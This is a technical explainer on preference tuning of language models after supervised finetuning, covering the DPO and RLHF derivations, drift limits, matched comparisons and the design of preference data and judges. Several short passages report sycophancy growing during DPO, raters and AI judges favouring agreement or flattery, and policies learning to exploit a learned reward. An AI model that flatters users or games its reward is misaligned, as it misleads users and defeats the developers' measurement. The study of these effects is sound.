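# Preference tuning after supervised finetuning: designing the data and limiting drift with DPO or RLHF

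## What preference tuning adds to a supervised-finetuned model

Preference tuning takes a large language model that can already answer in the wanted form and trains it on comparisons between answers to make the better ones more likely. Two stages normally come before it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In supervised finetuning (SFT), it learns to reproduce example responses token by token, and so picks up the layout, tone and length of an assistant's answer.

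Most preference tuning uses one of two methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older one. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler method, DPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons.

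### What the better answer alone can teach

Suppose a user says their train leaves at 9:40 and the station is a 25-minute walk away, and asks when to set off. One answer is "Leave by 9:10 and you will have five minutes to spare." Another is "Great question! Walking times vary with pace, weather and traffic lights, so it is always wise to plan ahead. With a 25-minute walk, setting off at about 9:10 should work well." Both are fluent and correct, but a developer who wants direct answers prefers the first because it has no padding.

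SFT on the direct answer minimises this loss, where x is the prompt, y_t is token number t of the example, and π is the probability that the model assigns:

L_SFT = − Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The padded answer does not appear in the sum. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Leave" as the opening word does lower the probability of alternatives such as "Great". But it also lowers the probability of "Set" and "By", either of which could open a good answer. How much each alternative is lowered depends only on the probability it already has, not on its quality.

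Supervised finetuning (SFT) on good responses can also make worse responses more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) finetuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the better responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of compared dialogue answers. The probability of the worse responses rose along with that of the better ones, and was sometimes higher. The two kinds of response share topic, vocabulary and register, so training on one also raises the probability of the other. Hong and colleagues note that some of this rise comes from a raw pretrained model learning to produce dialogue. A model that had already gone through SFT would probably show less of it.

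SFT on preferred answers still helps, and the gain can be calculated. Suppose a model gives direct answers half the time and padded answers the other half, and judges prefer the direct answer in 80% of pairs that contain one of each. The developer draws two answers per prompt, keeps the winner and finetunes on the winners. Direct answers make up 65% of the winners, so a model that fits them perfectly answers directly 65% of the time. That model wins 54.5% of comparisons against the original, while a model that always answered directly would win 65%.

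*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves more generally that the gain depends on how much the model's answers vary in their average chance of winning. When both answers in a pair come from the same model, the new win rate is one half plus twice that variance (here 0.5 + 2 × 0.0225 = 0.545). Further passes over the same winners cannot raise the win rate above this figure, because 35% of the training examples are still padded.

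A developer could skip the comparison and write consistently direct examples, which may well be enough for a property as simple as directness. Comparisons become attractive when judging responses takes less effort than writing them, and Rafailov and colleagues observe that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### Preference pairs, rewards and probabilities

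A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked better (the chosen response) and one marked worse (the rejected response). These labels are relative, so a chosen response can contain errors and a rejected one can be quite good. The labels also don't show which difference between the responses decided the choice. In the train example, it could have been the flattery, the length or the hedging.

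To learn from many such marks, both RLHF and DPO usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r, the reward, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). If the direct answer has a reward of 1.5 and the padded answer 0.5, the gap is 1 and the model predicts that a judge picks the direct answer 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt.

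Real judges disagree about as often as they would if the gaps between answers were modest. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same gap and the labelers judged independently, each would have picked the better answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Actual pairs surely vary, from near ties to obvious cases.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from an SFT model, removing its final layer so that it output a single number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next token. They asked labelers to rank four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs, so the loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and grows when the order is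 wrong.

Reward models predicted the preferences of labelers whose judgements they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers held out of training 69.6% of the time. The small difference suggests that the models had learned something the labelers shared. But in about three comparisons in ten, the score used for training would favor the response the labeler liked less.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

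The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each possible response. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the SFT model, used to measure how far the policy has drifted.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Take responses from the policy, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference, and average:

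KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose the direct and padded answers are the only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each half the time. If the tuned policy gives the direct answer 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats using natural logarithms. At 99%, it is about 0.64 nats. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical.

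The order of the two distributions matters. Averaging over the reference's responses instead would give 0.22 nats in the 80% case. Response length matters too, because the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. An average shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token answer.

KL divergence doesn't measure quality. A policy that gave the padded answer 80% of the time would also have a divergence of 0.19 nats from the reference. Keeping the divergence low therefore limits the effects of good and bad rewards equally.

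### RLHF and DPO in outline

RLHF did not begin with chatbots. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. InstructGPT brought it to a broad range of written instructions, in this order:

1. Labelers write example answers, and the developer finetunes the pretrained model on them. The SFT set for InstructGPT had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The SFT model answers another set of prompts, several times each. Labelers rank the answers, and the developer fits a reward model to the rankings (about 33,000 prompts).
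3. The policy, which starts as a copy of the SFT model, answers a further 31,000 prompts for which nobody has supplied labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The developer can collect new comparisons on the improved policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train again.

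The reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has learned from, so the third step includes a charge for drift. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

over its own responses, and the average of the log-ratio is the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets the price. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 but has a log-ratio of 5 nats counts for 1.5. One that scores 1.8 with a log-ratio of 1 nat counts for 1.7 and comes out ahead.

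Judges preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the SFT baseline in 73.4% of blind comparisons. This result does not show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the additional human judgements used in training.

DPO needs the same pairs but neither a separate reward model nor responses sampled during training. Rafailov and colleagues obtained its loss from the same penalised objective that RLHF maximises. The procedure runs as follows:

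1. Collect two responses per prompt, ideally from the SFT model, and have a judge mark the better one.
2. Freeze a copy of the SFT model as the reference policy and compute the log-probability it gives to each response.
3. Compute the same log-probabilities under the policy. For each response, subtract the reference's value and multiply by β. The result is the implicit reward.
4. Put the gap between the two implicit rewards through the logistic function, take the negative logarithm as the loss, and update the policy.

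When training starts, the policy and reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2 nats and the rejected one's has fallen by 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, the gap is 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and it pushes harder on pairs where the rejected response still has the higher implicit reward.

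Developers often use public preference pairs without having the SFT model that generated the responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first running SFT on the chosen responses and using the resulting model as the reference, so that it at least resembles the source of the data.

DPO's simplicity mattered for its adoption. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, recalls in his *Lecture 6* that most open "aligned" models in May 2023 had only been through SFT, and that people didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until about that autumn. He now treats DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within a longer process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes production RLHF as a cycle in which developers keep revising the preference data, reward models and test prompts.

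### Where the stage stands in current pipelines

Since 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has taken over much of the training after SFT. In RLVR, a program checks each response, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. Developers now need a reason to use preference tuning as well.

The most detailed public evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers apply SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly checkable rewards. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report scores after each stage. These are for the 7-billion-parameter chat model:

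| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat answers, compared by a language model) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

The chat score doubled during DPO and fell slightly afterwards. The score for following checkable instructions hardly changed until the RL stage. More surprisingly, DPO accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, holds that preference tuning works well for shaping taste but poorly for shaping correctness, and that developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work. This is a fair description of common practice, but it overstates the method's limits, at least where the pairs contrast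 better and worse reasoning, as many of Olmo 3's did.

Some developers skip preference tuning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that goes straight from SFT to RLVR, because a program could check the answers to every prompt in its training set and a reward model would only have added noise. That reasoning does not apply to requests for advice or difficult conversations.

Other recipes leave preference tuning until the end. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four RL stages after SFT. The first three consist almost entirely of checkable reasoning tasks, and the last covers general chat, style and instruction following. *Rufus-Air* (2026) also puts RLHF last, for two reasons. A policy can learn to exploit a learned reward, so the developers wanted to train against it as briefly as possible. Also, none of their earlier stages explicitly checked the final response for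 harmful or incoherent content.

Preference tuning is also used on large models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the release of a 550-billion-parameter model together with the reward model used for its RLHF.

Developers still rely on preference tuning mostly for behaviours that nobody has written a program to check. Olmo 3's developers used it for brevity, multi-turn conversation and general helpfulness. For Mistral's small chat models, *Ministral 3* (2026) reports a version of DPO in which the current policy generates two new answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. This matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or DPO on fixed pairs, and the developers found it particularly important for fixing responses that never end.

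Preference tuning can also add unintended behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during DPO. Later training on checkable rewards did not remove the behaviour.

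## How much depends on the algorithm, and how much on data and drift

RLHF and DPO work quite differently, but both aim at the same policy. They would arrive at it given the same preferences, the same β, unlimited data and models flexible enough to fit that data. Real training never meets those conditions, and the ways it falls short cause the practical differences between the two methods.

### The shared objective and its optimum

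For a prompt x, both methods look for the policy that maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the divergence and collecting everything under one sum gives

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y | x) · log { π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] }

The square brackets contain the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their total, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), turns them into a policy:

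π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The coefficient β appears inside an exponential, so changing it has a large effect. If one response's reward is one point higher than another's, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

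### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The formula for π* is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. RLHF avoids the sum by moving towards the optimum through sampling and small updates. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry preferences depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the term β · log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels:

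P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ( β · log [π*(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log [π*(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

This equation describes preferences in terms of the optimal policy, with no reward model and no Z(x). Putting the policy under training in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm, averaged over the pairs, gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = − average of log σ( β · log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

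This is the loss for a reward model with the implicit reward in place of the separate score. In principle, the substitution loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of rewards equivalent in this sense has a member in the log-ratio form.

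*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same log-ratio differently, starting from how the preference pairs were generated. It shows that when the pairs have a particular statistical relation to the reference and target policies, the log-ratio is the only form of reward that recovers the target policy. It also makes explicit the assumption that the dataset is large enough to cover all possible responses, which no real dataset comes close to doing for open-ended text.

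### A labelling error at three drift limits

Suppose a question has three possible responses. A is adequate and has a true reward of 1. B is better and has a true reward of 2. C sounds authoritative but is wrong, and has a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The labelers believe C, so the reward that best fits their labels is 3 for C, and still 1 for A and 2 for B.

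At β = 1, the three products are 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36 for A, 0.3 × exp(2) = 2.22 for B and 0.2 × exp(3) = 4.02 for C. They add up to 7.59, so C ends with a probability of 4.02/7.59, or 0.53. The table repeats the calculation for a tighter and a looser limit, and for a correct rating of C.

| β | Probability of C, correct labels | Probability of C, faulty labels | Average true reward, correct labels | Average true reward, faulty labels | Drift with faulty labels (nats) |
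|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 1.47 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 1.10. The labels determine whether C becomes more or less likely, and β determines by how much. With faulty labels, the loosest limit produces a model that gives the wrong answer almost every time. The tightest limit keeps the damage small, but with correct labels it would also prevent most of the improvement, raising the average to only 1.22 when 1.97 was possible.

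The calculation doesn't depend on the algorithm. An RLHF run with reward scores of 1, 2 and 3 has this optimum, and so does a DPO run on pairs in which the three responses beat each other at the Bradley-Terry rates for those scores. Switching from one method to the other would therefore not change the error.

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model at all. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO converges to without that assumption. They treat the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, and find the optimum

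π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x)]^(1/β)

The policy moves towards whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. Suppose 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected answers contain padding, and the answers are otherwise alike. Training to the optimum would multiply the odds of a padded answer by 2.25 at β = 1, and by more than 3,000 at β = 0.1. A real run would move in the same direction but usually stop well before the optimum.

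Pan and colleagues infer that DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails. This is true if RLHF has a better reward from another source. But a sufficiently flexible reward model trained on the same pairs minimises a loss of the same form and would learn the same ratio of chosen to rejected frequencies.

### Where the algorithms part

With a finite dataset, the outcome depends on which comparisons happen to be in it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a problem of experimental design. A developer draws n pairs from some sampling scheme, obtains the labels and runs DPO, and the resulting policy varies with the draw. The reward model in RLHF also depends on which pairs are drawn, but RLHF and DPO handle the missing comparisons differently.

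Suppose the pairs in the example compare A with B and never include C. The DPO loss has no term for C, so C's probability can change without directly affecting the loss. In RLHF, the policy will sometimes generate C during training. The reward model then scores C, possibly wrongly, based on what it learned from other responses, and the objective penalizes any drift towards C.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that DPO can favour a policy that RLHF cannot produce. In their example, the reference policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.5 each and C zero, and the training data is a single pair in which A is preferred to B. A policy that gives A 0.1, B zero and C 0.9 still has the lowest possible DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of B to A. RLHF cannot produce this policy because it multiplies each reference probability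 by a factor based on the reward, so C's probability stays at zero.

The proof relies on that exact zero, which a language model never assigns. If the reference gave C a probability of one in a billion, RLHF could reach a similar policy if its reward model were badly mistaken. At β = 1, C's score would have to exceed A's by about 22 points, which is unlikely. At β = 0.1, about 2 points would be enough. So RLHF's protection against unfamiliar responses depends partly on the drift limit too.

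Xu and colleagues also tested the point with small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the preference pairs. The reward model overrated some missing responses as well, but the drift penalty during PPO training kept their probabilities low.

The other main difference is in what each model has to learn. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy has to express the same preference through its token probabilities, from the first token on. To lower the probability of opening with "Great question!" by the right amount, it needs an estimate of how good such answers turn out to be, on average, when the reference policy completes them. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show that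 this makes the policy's target more complicated than the reward itself, and that the method with the advantage depends on which model is too weak:

- If both models can represent their targets and data are unlimited, RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum.
- If the reward model is adequate but the policy cannot represent π*, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. It looks for the best policy available under the objective, whereas DPO looks for the policy that best fits the preference labels, and these can be different compromises.
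- If the policy is adequate but the reward model is too simple, DPO does at least as well, because RLHF optimises a distorted score.
- If both are too weak, either can come out ahead.

When data is limited and preferences depend on only a few features, a reward model can learn them more accurately than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n preference pairs, the squared error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity can shrink in proportion to k · log(d)/n, whereas DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k · log(d)/n is about a third of d/n, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify.

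This theorem has limited practical value. The lower bound for DPO applies once n is on the order of d², or about a million pairs in this case. At that size, the guarantee for the easily computed version of the reward estimator is no better than DPO's. The proven gap therefore holds only for a version that searches directly for the best k features, which is rarely feasible for a large model.

The experiments are more persuasive. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from a publicly available safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward, whether the labels marked the better answer or the safer one. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison by Razin and colleagues in which DPO again learned the reward less well, on larger models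 from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

### Comparisons on matched data

The first results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and PPO to train the same 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

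A smaller experiment in the same work, on movie reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so reward could be plotted against KL divergence over 22 runs. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of drift, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores. Since the two methods share an optimum, PPO's shortfall must have come from poorer optimisation in that implementation rather than from its objective.

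PPO's results vary widely with its implementation. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter code model with PPO, using test results as the reward, and measured the share of introductory programming problems it solved in at least one of five attempts. The SFT model solved 38.6%. Basic PPO with batches of 64 lowered this to 18.0%. Three changes raised it to 44.4%: rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each response was, using larger batches, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. The last change also loosens the limit on drift, since the model no longer has to stay near its starting point.

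With this improved setup, PPO overtook DPO on dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with each method and used GPT-4 to compare the answers. PPO won 42% of the comparisons, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives PPO a win rate of 56%. This lead is modest and smaller than either method's lead over the SFT model.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these matched comparisons. Every run started from the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, and used one of five preference datasets with either DPO or PPO. PPO's reward model and prompts came from the same dataset as DPO's pairs. No run used more than 60,908 labelled examples. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks in areas such as reasoning, coding, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8.

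| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (public votes on chatbot answers) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange (votes on forum answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF (human comparisons of dialogue) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic, rated on several aspects) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scores higher than DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. The best and worst datasets differ by 6.3 points with either algorithm. Comparing these two figures somewhat overstates the importance of the data, because the first is an average difference between two options and the second is the gap between the extremes of five. A fairer measure is the average change in score when a developer exchanges one of these datasets for another at random, which is 2.9 points under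 DPO and 2.8 under PPO. By that measure, the choice of data still matters about four times as much as the choice of algorithm.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, reaches the same conclusion from less suitable numbers. It cites Ivison and colleagues for an 8% improvement from better data and 2.5% from using PPO. But the 8% is a gain over the SFT model in instruction following and truthfulness, while the 2.5% is PPO's largest advantage over DPO in mathematics.

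The five datasets also rank in the same order under both algorithms. This supports using low-compute DPO runs to select data before training with PPO, though five datasets is a small sample. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), which compares preference datasets under a fixed DPO procedure, cautions that the data a model needs can depend heavily on the training method.

PPO and DPO differed more on some individual skills than they did on average. PPO led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores were within a point of each other. Training on the Chatbot Arena data made both models much less safe than the SFT model, which scored 91.8, so PPO only reduced a problem that the data had caused.

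These runs share a starting model and labelled data, but they may drift by different amounts. Ivison and colleagues found that tuning β mattered for PPO's performance. Some of the measured gap between the algorithms may therefore come from different limits on drift.

### When the choice of algorithm matters more

The largest difference between PPO and DPO on the same preference data appeared when the pairs were a poor match for the starting model. Xu and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then trained it on SafeRLHF, a set of expert comparisons of safe and unsafe answers. PPO raised the share of safe responses from 41.6% to 99.5%, while DPO reached only 55.4%.

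Changing the starting model and the pairs closed most of this gap without any change to the DPO loss. Additional SFT on safe responses from the same dataset raised DPO's result to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. That last step lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, while PPO scored 1.69 without any filtering. These results support both cleaning the data and using PPO, which was far less affected by data that didn't fit the model.

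Algorithm choice also matters when a developer has a reliable way to score new responses. On CodeContests, a set of difficult programming problems, Xu and colleagues rewarded PPO for passing tests and trained DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, PPO 22.4% and DPO none. A version of DPO that generated its own programs and labelled them with the tests solved 3.2%. Because these methods did not learn from identical labels, the result is weak evidence about ordinary preference data. It shows how much a policy can gain from training on its own responses with a reliable score, at least if it is capable enough to begin with. On the introductory problems of the other coding benchmark, PPO improved the 34-billion-parameter model by 5.8 points and the 13-billion one by 2.7, but made the 7-billion one slightly worse.

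The gains from a learned reward model are less certain. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the larger one increased the improvement over SFT from 5.8 to 10.3 points. When they were used for PPO training, the larger one raised the overall average by only 0.6 points, and most of that came from a 5-point gain in grade-school mathematics.

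The prompts that PPO trains on are unlabeled data, and choosing them poorly can lower scores more than changing the algorithm does. Ivison and colleagues repeated part of their work on Llama 3 8B. They describe DPO as the better method there, but they report scores of 64.1 for DPO, 64.9 for PPO and 65.8 for PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model. Adding more mathematics and coding prompts to that last run reduced its score to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3.

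Whether RLHF or DPO does better can depend on the capacity of the policy and the reward model, as the theory of Shi and colleagues implies. They tested this on GPT-2 Large with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward, comparing RLHF with a version of DPO that samples new responses during training. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model, while DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. A weak reward model may explain some of DPO's early success, since Shi and colleagues describe the one in the original DPO experiments as relatively weak. Their experiments are small, with three repetitions each, and are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in a modern model.

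In practice, cost often decides the choice of algorithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO at four to eight times the training cost of the simpler methods, and recommends it mainly when the preference pairs cover too few kinds of response or when the model needs to explore beyond them. Reinforcement learning also takes more tuning. For *StatLLaMA* (2026), a project to build a language model for statistics, the developers first tried GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to a prompt against each other. Gains on one benchmark often came with losses on another, and the results changed with the settings and the mix of training data, so they switched to DPO. A small team may gain more from working on the preference pairs than from tuning PPO or GRPO.

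## Deciding which behaviour to reward and who judges it

Before generating responses for the preference pairs, the developer has to define what makes one answer better than another, find prompts on which the SFT model's answers differ in that respect, and choose a judge. RLHF and DPO both train on the resulting labels without checking them, so a bad decision at this stage affects the finished model.

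### Writing rules for comparison

A good rule leads two people who see the same pair of answers to the same choice. "Be direct" doesn't do this reliably. For the question about the 9:40 train, a better rule would be "If both answers are correct, prefer the one that gives the departure time first, and don't count a warning as padding if it could change when the user sets off."

Loose wording leaves room for odd interpretations. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to turn a health worker's instructions into a formula for choosing which mothers should receive a phone call. One instruction was to prioritise midday calls. After DPO with some of the preference labels reversed, the model gave the largest weight to the slot from 10:30 to 12:30 and a smaller one to the slot from 12:30 to 3:00. A definition of "midday"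 would have let the judge check whether those weights followed the instruction.

The broadest possible rule is to ask which response is better overall. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that this question makes raters reward agreement, because an answer that agrees with the user tends to look better, and that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. The second claim is too strong. In the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* examined pairs in which exactly one response endorsed something the user had assumed. If the assumption was true, the endorsing response was the chosen one 87.3% of the time. If it was false, the figure was 10.6%. These labels came from an AI judge and from a rule that a larger model's answer beats a smaller one's,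 so they don't show that human raters would do as well. (The model became more sycophantic anyway, through traits passed on by the models that wrote the responses.)

Rules are also needed to settle conflicts between aims. If a user asks how to open a locked car, raters who put helpfulness first will choose a response that explains, and raters who put safety first will choose one that refuses. If they split evenly, the labels imply a reward gap of zero, and the model learns nothing about a case the developer cares about. One solution is to rank the aims, such as by preferring a refusal only if the explanation would substantially help someone planning harm. Another is to collect the two judgements separately and combine them later, which lets the developer change the balance without new labels. The safety dataset that Shi and colleagues used has separate labels for the better and the safer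 answer.

The dataset also needs pairs in which the refusal is the worse answer. Without them, a model can become safer but much less helpful, as happened when Xu and colleagues ran DPO only on pairs of one safe and one unsafe response.

In some pairs, neither answer is better. If the interface forces a choice, the rater picks more or less at random, and DPO treats the result as a real preference. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, represent a tie as a label with a reliability of one half, which removes the pair's influence on training. A developer can instead give the pair a soft label of 0.5, which averages the DPO loss over both possible orders. That loss is lowest when the two implicit rewards are equal, so it keeps the relative odds of the two answers the same as under the reference policy. Removing the pair makes sense when raters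 couldn't compare the answers, while a soft label makes sense when they found them equally good. Forced choices do the most harm when raters all break ties the same way, such as by picking the friendlier answer, because the model then learns that preference.

### Choosing prompts on which answers differ

A prompt is useful only if its answers differ in the behaviour being rewarded. If the SFT model shows that behaviour in a fraction p of its answers, two independent samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p). With two samples for each of 1,000 prompts, a developer can expect 500 useful pairs at p = 0.5, 180 at p = 0.1 and about 20 at p = 0.01.

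Before the main labelling effort, the developer can run a small trial by sampling several answers to each candidate prompt and having a judge mark which ones show the wanted behaviour. The developer then keeps the prompts that produce both kinds of answer. If each answer has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, a set of eight contains both kinds 57% of the time, against 18% for a set of two. If the model never shows the behaviour, sampling more won't help, and the developer needs further SFT or responses from another model.

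The prompts should also include cases that call for the opposite behaviour. If every user in the dataset is mistaken, the labels are equally consistent with "contradict the user" and "correct false claims". The dataset therefore also needs prompts where the user is right and the agreeing answer is marked better. Similarly, training on refusals needs harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Human raters, AI judges and user signals

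Human raters can apply judgement that nobody has written down, but their time is expensive and they disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, about 16% of labels would be wrong if all the disagreement came from independent mistakes, and none would be wrong if the raters simply valued different things.

This ambiguity makes published noise rates hard to interpret. Citing earlier work, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a range of 20% to 40% for real datasets in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise at 5% to 20% but provides no measurement to support this.

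Kim and colleagues add that the same person may judge a pair differently at different times. Raters also share biases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

An AI judge is a language model that compares two responses, usually with written principles in its prompt. Its main attraction is that it can make many comparisons. Kim and colleagues considered human annotation too costly for their health task, so they used GPT-4o mini to compare 50 pairs of responses for each of 190 instructions, ten times per pair, for a total of 95,000 judgements.

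Asking the judge to compare the same two responses repeatedly produces a graded label. If it picks the first response seven times out of ten, the estimated preference is 0.7, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. Kim and colleagues describe two ways to get a graded label without repeated queries: asking the judge for a number, or reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens for each verdict. All three methods measure how undecided the judge is, but they don't detect bias, because a judge that always prefers flattery shows no indecision.

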